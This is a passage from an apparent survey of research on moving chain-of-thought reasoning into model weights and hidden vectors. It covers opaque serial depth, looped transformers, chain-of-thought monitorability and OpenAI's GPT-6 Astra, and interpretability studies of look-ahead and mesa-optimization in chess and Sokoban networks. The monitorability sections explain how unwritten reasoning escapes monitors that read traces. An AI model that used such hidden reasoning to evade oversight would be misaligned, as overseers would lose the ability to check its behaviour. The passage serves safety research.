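| CODI | 55.6% / 12.8% | 61.1% / 15.5% |
| LoRi | 54.9% / 13.9% | 79.3% / 26.1% |
| Written reasoning | 58.4% / 20.1% | 76.6% / 34.3% |

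On the larger model, LoRi did slightly better than written reasoning on ordinary problems and answered about five times faster, but it remained 8 points behind on the harder problems. Using more than five vectors did not help.

These methods produce all their vectors in one block, so they can't use a calculator or search engine along the way. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) alternates between vectors and text. After every three vectors, the model writes either a tool call or its answer. If it calls a tool, it reads the result as text and continues with three more vectors, so harder questions can receive more computation.

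With Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, this system averaged 74.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.5% for an agent that trained on the same examples and wrote out its reasoning. It ran the model 40 times per question instead of 110. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, it scored 60.6% against 58.5%, with 42 runs instead of 244. The measured speedup was about 2.3 to 2.4 times, smaller than the reduction in runs. Do and colleagues suggest that long written reasoning accumulates errors. Their system also had extra help in training from a decoder that had to reconstruct the missing text from each vector.

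### Masked self-distillation

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod et al., 2026) applied internalization to models that had already learned to write thousands of reasoning tokens. The teacher and student are copies of the same Qwen3 model. The teacher runs in thinking mode, and the student starts in a mode that skips the long reasoning trace.

For each problem x, the teacher writes a trace z of m tokens, and the researchers keep only problems that it solves. They then give the teacher the first part of its trace, a fraction α. The student receives only the problem and writes a response y. Training minimizes

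L(α) = E_{x, y∼π_S} [ Σ_t KL( π_S(·|x, y_{<t}) ‖ π_T(·|x, z_{≤αm}, y_{<t}) ) ],

where π_S is the student, π_T is the frozen teacher, and y_{<t} is the response so far. If α is 0.5 and the trace has 2,000 tokens, the teacher continues from token 1,000. The student has to continue in the same way without having seen or written those 1,000 tokens. At α = 1, the teacher has the whole trace, so the student should go straight to the solution.

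This is context distillation on the student's own responses. The KL divergence takes the student's distribution first, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The student therefore tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely continuations instead of covering them all.

The table gives accuracy and average response length for Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained one set of students on GSM8K and another on graph coloring, where the model must color a graph's vertices so that no two connected vertices share a color. The training graphs had 10 vertices and 18 connections, and needed three or four colors. The harder graphs had 30 connections and needed six colors. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics competition.

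| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Graph coloring | Harder graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, thinking | 94.2% (2,332) | 61.1% (18,190) | 91.9% (6,185) | 45.4% (15,489) |
| Student before training | 86.1% (258) | 18.9% (5,552) | 29.2% (1,576) | 13.7% (1,254) |
| α = 0 | 93.5% (1,061) | 46.7% (12,598) | 92.3% (6,369) | 46.7% (12,439) |
| α = 0.3 | 92.7% (1,961) | 54.4% (14,673) | 95.8% (4,112) | 71.1% (9,384) |
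| α = 0.7 | 92.9% (1,124) | 44.4% (13,146) | 97.5% (3,274) | 79.5% (6,906) |
| α = 1 | 91.4% (302) | 17.8% (1,609) | 11.5% (67) | 10.5% (66) |

On GSM8K, the student with α = 1 came within 3 points of the teacher and used about an eighth of the tokens. But it already solved 86.1% of the problems before training, so it had little to gain. It also still wrote about 300 tokens, which is enough for plenty of written calculation, since the worked steps in the version of GSM8K that Deng and colleagues used in 2023 had a median length of 59 tokens. This student is better described as reasoning briefly than as having fully internalized its reasoning. On AIME, where the teacher's long traces helped a lot, the student did no better than before training.

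Graph coloring is a stricter test because the answer is a list of vertices and colors, which takes about 67 tokens. At α = 1, the student learned to give this list immediately, but the colors were usually wrong. It did worse than before training, probably because it no longer wrote the 1,500 tokens of work that had helped it. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, falling from 33.2% to 22.1% while its teacher scored 95.5%.

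Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization is not feasible for graph coloring, but another of their experiments suggests a narrower conclusion. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter model directly on the teacher's final answers, it correctly colored 88.7% of new graphs of the training type, using 68 tokens. A short answer can therefore contain the result of a learned coloring procedure. But the model solved only 11.4% of the harder graphs and no GSM8K problems, on which it wrote until it reached the token limit. The α = 1 student still solved 87.0% of GSM8K after training on graphs. The comparison is uneven because direct training used about 150 times as many problem presentations as masked self-distillation, but it still shows that a model can succeed on familiar problems without learning a general method.

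Partial internalization worked much better. Students with α between 0.3 and 0.7 beat their teacher by about 4 to 6 points on ordinary graphs, and the α = 0.7 student beat it by 34 points on harder ones. The researchers attribute these gains to the students' practice on their own responses, but the α = 0 student practiced the same way and scored about the same as the teacher. A likelier explanation is that the teacher gives better guidance when it starts from the first part of a successful trace. The students may have learned to continue as if they had already made a good start.

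The savings depend on the task. In Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, partially trained students matched the teacher but saved only a few hundred tokens, and they generated more tokens than the teacher on problems with more numbers.

### Internalizing parity in log₂ k stages

Internalization has a mathematical guarantee in one simple setting, the parity problem. The input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model has to discover which k. For n = 30 and k = 8, there are 5,852,925 possible sets. A gradient-based method trained on answers alone, with only a polynomial number of examples and approximate gradient measurements, cannot do meaningfully better than guessing.

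A chain of thought makes the problem easier by multiplying two numbers at a time, so the model has to find only two relevant values for each step. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can learn from these steps and then do without them after log₂ k stages of training. Deleting the chain one token at a time would take k − 1 stages.

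Suppose k = 8 and the relevant numbers are 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 1. The chain of thought has seven products:

- Multiplying neighboring pairs gives −1, 1, 1 and −1.
- Multiplying these in pairs gives −1 and −1.
- Multiplying the last two gives the answer, 1.

Training takes three stages and uses one new layer in each:

1. The training sequence includes all seven products. Layer 1 learns to compute the four products of pairs.
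2. Zeros replace those four products. Layer 2 learns to compute the two products in the second row from the hidden states that layer 1 produces.
3. Zeros replace those two products as well. Layer 3 learns to multiply the two values that layer 2 produces, which gives the answer.

Each layer multiplies pairs of values, each 1 or −1, by averaging them. If its attention gives equal weight to the two correct values, their average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. A fixed function then turns 1 and −1 into 1, and 0 into −1, which is the product. At the end of training, the network finds the answer in one pass. The positions that held the written products now contain zeros, but the network still uses them as working space.

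The theorem applies when n is large and k is a power of two that grows in proportion to n. Each stage needs slightly more than n² examples and a single training step, and the final error is exponentially small with high probability. In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy after four stages. Each layer's attention settled on the two correct values for every product.

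Huang and colleagues train only the attention weights, and they design the connections so that each layer handles one row of products. The network has to learn which values to multiply, but the design already divides the work among its layers. Ordinary reasoning has no such structure, so applying the method to a language model would require a rule for deciding which steps to remove together.

### When compression fails

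Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use parity in *Chain Of Thought Compression* to explain why removing steps can make learning much harder. They define an order-r interaction as a result that depends on r values together and on no smaller group of them. For example, a product of two numbers has order 2. If training hides the products of pairs and nothing else carries their values, the next product depends on four of the original numbers and has order 4.

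In their model, the useful part of the training signal shrinks as m^(−r), where m is the length of the context. The random noise is about 1/(m·√N) for N training examples. The signal exceeds the noise only if N is at least about

m^(2(r−1)),

leaving out constants and a logarithm. With 30 positions, an order-2 step needs on the order of 900 examples, and an order-4 step needs 729 million.

The staged training of Huang and colleagues avoids this jump. Layer 1 already computes the products of pairs by the time they disappear from the text, so layer 2 still has to learn a step of order 2. Li and colleagues use a similar idea in their method, ALiCoT, which trains each continuous token to carry the content of the step it replaces. On a 16-number parity problem, training without this alignment took up to 314,000 steps, while ALiCoT took at most 33,400.

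With ALiCoT, Qwen3-4B solved 95.0% of logic puzzles that each required 3 to 10 linked steps, compared with 77.9% using continuous tokens without ALiCoT training. Both versions ran 54 times faster than written reasoning, which solved all the puzzles.

Some problems can be solved without intermediate steps. A model may link the Louvre to Europe directly, without going through Paris and France, because the two often occur together in text. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible and found many of these shortcuts in commonsense datasets and fewer in mathematics datasets. Solgi and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on written reasoning greatly improved its mathematics, but on coding, science and commonsense questions it did little or no better than ordinary training.

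Graph coloring probably resembles the harder problems, since changing one vertex can force changes in many others. At α = 1, masked self-distillation also removes the whole trace at once. The parity theory predicts difficulty in such a case, though its proofs do not cover graph coloring or full-sized language models.

### Losing the readable trace

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the same network usually writes both the steps and the answer, and no separate component scores the alternatives. Some traces include checks. In one graph-coloring trace, Qwen3-8B compares each vertex's color with its neighbors' colors and writes "Correct". But an engineer can't replace the standard used in that check the way they could replace a cost function. Internalizing such a trace therefore removes a readable record of intermediate steps rather than an editable objective. Deng and colleagues list the loss of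 that record among the limitations of stepwise internalization.

How much people lose depends on whether the record was faithful, meaning it described the computation that produced the answer. Kalwar and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 as showing no causal connection between the correctness of a trace and that of the answer, and two more as showing that the length of a trace does not track the difficulty of the problem. The titles of two of the first four make the weaker claim that written reasoning is not always faithful. Deng and colleagues also point to research in which models improved by writing meaningless filler tokens, so written tokens can help without explaining anything.

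Other results show that the content of the steps can matter. GPT-2 Small solved every nine-digit multiplication in its test when it wrote out the partial products, and none when it was trained only on answers. In the logic puzzles, ALiCoT used the same number of extra tokens as the weaker method, so its advantage came from the information in those tokens. But in both cases, researchers supplied correct steps as training targets. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can depend on its intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that a general-purpose model's own explanations are faithful.

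A trace is more likely to contain necessary computation when the model fails without it. Qwen3-4B could solve most GSM8K problems without its long trace, so removing the trace may have hidden little that the answer depended on. By contrast, GPT-2 Small needed written steps to learn multiplication and later computed the answer without writing them. People could check the partial products before internalization, but afterward they would have to look for them in the hidden states.

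Partial internalization can also make the remaining text harder to follow. Kalwar and colleagues found that their students outperformed the teacher at graph coloring but wrote traces that seemed disconnected, as if they began in the middle of an argument.

Some systems that reason in vectors can still write out their reasoning on request. The 8-billion-parameter LoRi model averaged 63.6% across three benchmarks when it wrote its reasoning and 62.9% when it used vectors. But the written reasoning is a separate calculation and doesn't necessarily describe what happened in the vectors. LoRi's main loss matches averages over all the steps, so individual vectors don't have to correspond to individual written steps.

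When TAC-CoT calls a tool, a reader can see each search query and its results, but not why the model chose that query. If the model answers without calling a tool, it leaves no written steps.

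## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it

Training can move reasoning into a network's weights, but it doesn't add layers. Each layer builds on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it produces its next token. For a longer chain of steps, the model has to carry intermediate results forward in written tokens or some other way.

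### Why long computations need layers or tokens

When a transformer processes a token, each layer can read what lower layers computed for all the earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. The top layer's result gets back to the bottom only when the model picks a token and that token becomes the next input.

Working in parallel can shorten some calculations, as when the parity network multiplied eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven sequential steps. But Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that some problems probably have no such shortcut. Under widely believed conjectures, these include planning in a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing actions whose effects are partly random. If these conjectures hold, a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve every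 such planning problem exactly in one pass as the problems grow, regardless of training. It can still learn good answers to common cases, as the chess networks did.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They break the network into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path between interpretable steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so they construct one circuit and report its depth as an upper bound.

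One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes two sequential operations. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function again, which takes four. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes three, so the network has a depth of 9.

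For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text's length raises the bound by only 20 operations.

A transformer that writes 1,000 tokens may carry out a computation 1,000 forward passes long, but it writes a token after each pass, so no unwritten part of the computation is longer than one pass. If the model feeds its hidden state back instead of a token, as Coconut does, it can compute over many passes without writing anything.

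### What counts as an interpretable step

The result depends heavily on which steps people accept as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. The paper comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It accepts a model's written tokens as interpretable under three conditions:

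- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- Later training did not add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody modified the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own hidden states.

This rule counts tokens as interpretable even if people can't follow the reasoning, as when a trace becomes garbled during reinforcement learning. The measure therefore describes how much computation a model could do between tokens, not whether the tokens are clear or accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

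Ordinary distillation doesn't change a model's opaque serial depth, because it alters the network's weights but not how many operations the network runs between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues apply this to stepwise internalization, which doesn't make each pass any deeper. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply without written steps by making better use of the layers it already had. Distillation can therefore bring a model closer to the limit that opaque serial depth sets on unwritten reasoning, but it can't raise that limit.

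The paper also counts operations differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, allowing each one to be any function of two 32-bit numbers. This reduces the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

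With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the total is 32·(48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624 operations. Doubling the width adds only 128 operations, about 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Depth has grown slowly across open models, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. None of the open models that write out their reasoning has a depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep dividing it the same way, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers have instead lengthened computations mainly by having models write more.

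The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth, partly because each layer repeats a normalization many times. This normalization takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain much reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure to a flaw in their definition.

### Tasks that need written steps

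*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested what happens when models have no room to write their reasoning. Three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered questions from five benchmarks. In one condition, they could write up to 2,048 tokens. In the other, they had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, which is enough for an answer but not for a worked solution.

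Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which rely more on factual knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points. The table shows how the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, did on GSM8K problems of different lengths.

| Calculation steps | Problems | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
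| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answers became much less accurate as the number of steps increased, while answers with written reasoning stayed above 90% accuracy. The last row covers only 14 problems, but MATH showed the same pattern. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, because writing helped about as much when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems.

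The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. The models may have seen these questions in training, and they already answered up to 95% of them correctly without reasoning, which left little room to improve. Writing more tokens also gives a model both more computation and a place to store intermediate results, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The direct scores also don't show the most a model could do without writing out its reasoning, because nobody had trained these models to do that. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 23% of GSM8K directly, while Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, reached 51% after stepwise internalization.

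### Looped and full-bandwidth transformers

Developers can also raise the limit on unwritten reasoning with a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that runs the same 22 layers twice. It behaves like a 44-layer network but needs memory for only 22 layers of weights, though it does almost twice as much computation as it would with a single pass.

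A full-bandwidth transformer connects the top of the network to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, note that an ordinary transformer discards its top-layer state after choosing a token. Their model keeps that state, h, and combines it with the embedding e of the chosen token, the list of numbers that represents it. The next input is

(W_H·h) ⊙ σ(W_G·e),

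where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the state passes through. Unlike Coconut, the model still writes a token at every step, but it also sends itself a vector that people can't read.

In tests, a 1-billion-parameter version of this model matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text. The feedback added less than 1% to the computation per token, and the model often wrote shorter reasoning.

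Wang and colleagues write that their method does not increase the asymptotic serial depth of generating text, while Sheffield and colleagues list it among the designs that would increase opaque depth most. Both can be true. In ordinary and full-bandwidth transformers, a computation can run through every layer for every token. In an ordinary transformer, it has to go through a written token after each pass, whereas in a full-bandwidth transformer it can continue through the vectors and bypass the text.

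The table shows how each change affects opaque serial depth under the Redwood rule.

| Change to an ordinary transformer | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Distilling written steps into the weights | Unchanged |
| Running all the layers k times per token | About k times as large |
| Reasoning in m vectors before answering | About m times as large |
| Passing the top-layer state along over T tokens | Up to about T times as large |

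Looping and feedback add unwritten computation each time the model runs, whereas distillation does its extra computation once, in training. Developers can combine these methods, and a looped student model should be able to internalize longer chains of steps.

### Chain-of-thought monitorability

AI companies have a practical reason to track unwritten reasoning, because they use written reasoning to check what their models are doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. The monitor, usually another language model, might read a reasoning trace and judge whether a hint influenced the answer, or whether the model that wrote the trace cheated on a programming task. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind to compare its models over time.

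Monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Training a model to reason briefly saves that computation but gives monitors less to read.

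### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of the model used recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes efficiency as the motive and mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The saving depends on what the looped model is compared with. With its second pass, Nanbeige uses less memory than a 44-layer network but more computation than it would with a single pass.

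Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By comparison, 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors would increase depth a thousandfold. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

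Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor of the Redwood paper, also warned that the number of loops, though low for now, could easily be increased. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had coauthored a 2025 paper asking developers to report on changes of this kind.

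Published research gives mixed evidence on how far developers could increase the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a literature summary written by a language model. The summary lists Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 32 loops in training and could run 64, but also Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only two. Nanbeige's developers found barely any gain from using more than two loops. If that holds for the largest models, companies will have little reason to add many loops.

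OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company does not blame the architecture. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not specifically explain Astra's greater controllability, which is its ability to shape its written reasoning when told to. The system card also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it does not rule out architecture as a cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, as does lower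 perplexity (more accurate text prediction). Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

The available figures can't show how much Astra's depth contributed to its gain in reasoning without writing. According to the system card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites research on open models which found that this length doubles with about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 2.4 times as many layers, which is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the open models differed in more than depth, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better pretraining could also have produced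 much of the gain.

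## Look-ahead and goals inside distilled networks

A deep network can carry out several dependent steps in one pass, so a student trained on a search's outputs might learn to run a small search internally. That search would need an evaluator, which researchers might be able to find and change. Good play doesn't show whether a network searches, because different internal procedures can choose the same moves, so researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input.

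### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A network that plays well could be choosing its moves in at least three ways:

- **Stored heuristics.** The network links features of the current position directly to good moves. For example, it may favor a knight move that attacks two pieces because that pattern usually pays off.
- **Look-ahead along one line.** The network represents a likely continuation, and the later moves in it affect the choice of the first.
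- **Search.** The network represents several continuations, scores their outcomes and picks the first move of the best one.

If the network looks ahead, researchers should be able to read a particular future move from its activations, and disrupting that information should change the move it chooses now. The disruption should have no special effect if the network uses only heuristics. Only search requires anything like an evaluator, so evidence for search has to include scores for competing lines, and changing a score should change which line wins.

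Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish search from merely representing a plan (a sequence of future actions). A network causally represents its plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activations and editing those activations changes the network's actions to match the edited plan.

### Mesa-optimization

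*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes that training can produce a network that searches. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training algorithm is the base optimizer. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

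Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer could infer from a system's actions even if the system optimizes nothing.

A mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. Suppose a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If its internal objective were to reach red things, it would earn full reward in training but go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

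A simple model in the paper suggests when training might favor internal search. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has P units of optimization to spend. Producing a network that can do x units of optimization for itself costs f(x). The base optimizer divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

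If f(x) = x², for example, the best x is N/2. With 10 situations the network should do 5 units of its own optimization, and with 100 it should do 50, provided P is at least 2,500. Varied environments thus favor search. Hubinger and colleagues give chess and Go as examples and think a network playing chess well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that pressure toward compact networks should favor mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to meet an objective, because a search procedure can be shorter than a list of all its answers. Pressure toward fast networks should have the opposite effect. A distilled policy faces both pressures, since it has a limited number of weights and a fixed number of layers. It is trained to match the teacher's choices, so any internal objective that led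 to those choices on the training positions would satisfy the training objective, even if the internal objective was not winning.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a distilled search policy because it learned by supervised training on tree-search results from an earlier model. The researchers ran it without any external search. Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned a larger Leela network.

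Because the network treats each square as a separate input, researchers can ask where it stores information about a move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve these. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

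Their first method was activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak network's. They then ran the strong network on the original position while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the network's choice changed, those activations carried information the choice depended on.

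The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

In the second method, Jenner and colleagues traced how this information moves through the network. A transformer's attention heads copy information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they set only this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

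Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, while still letting them represent the move itself. Such blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do on its new square.

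The researchers also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from the trained network.

These results are strong evidence for look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also did not fully describe the mechanism, and they chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

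### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move was near the limit of the look-ahead, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one.

The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the third move went elsewhere. It was also more active when the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The same pattern of squares could activate the head whether the pattern began at the first move or the third, so the network had learned something reusable. But a general tree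 search would depend less on where pieces land.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave similar probabilities. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's line often made the network more likely to choose A, and patching the one in A's line often made it more likely to choose B. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the choice.

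A search would produce this result, but the result doesn't show that the network scores the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so weakening the support for B raises the probability of A even if the network assesses each line separately. Cruz found no stored score for either line and could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

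### Correct moves that the network discards

Look-ahead does not always determine the final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed activations from each layer of the same network directly to its output stage to see what move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final layer chose another. In a set of 8,648 such puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one.

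The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and disrupting the move's landing square still affected the output. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the teacher's objective did not cause the error. The error was an amortization gap, meaning that the network failed to reproduce the search's result, probably because such positions were rare or absent in training.

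Sandmann and colleagues also used the network's value head to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. It rated the correct move higher in 97% of the puzzles. Leela has an evaluator that people can query, but its policy does not simply pick the move this evaluator rates highest, and replacing the value head would not change the policy's choices.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. They adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The adjustment changed the network's style of play in a predictable direction without giving it a new goal.

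### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no search to imitate. These networks are recurrent, meaning they reuse the same layers and keep a memory between moves. Hubinger and colleagues expect such memory to make internal optimization more likely.

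Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before acting.

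Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in specially built levels where the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when the added patterns came from trained probes and when they came from random ones.

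| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained / random | Box's route: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The plans clearly control behavior. But an edit counted as a success only if the agent still put every box on a target, so the experiment changed the agent's route but not its goal.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans in harder levels, where a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

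In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the plans to particular groups of activations, each representing movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path square by square. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another path replace it. If two paths conflict at a square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this competition, both paths stayed active.

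This mechanism has several features of search, including alternative plans and a way to choose between them. The paper concludes that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether the strength of an activation counts as an explicit objective.

The network's objective is at least unusual. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the activations do not measure path length. The network usually takes the shorter path because planned paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. No number in the network represents the step penalty, so an engineer could not simply double it. The researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths, but only by using their knowledge of how paths grow.

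The Sokoban results show that planning can develop without a search teacher, so Leela's look-ahead need not be a copy of the tree search that generated its training data. It may have developed because looking ahead helps in chess.

### The proposal to retarget a learned search

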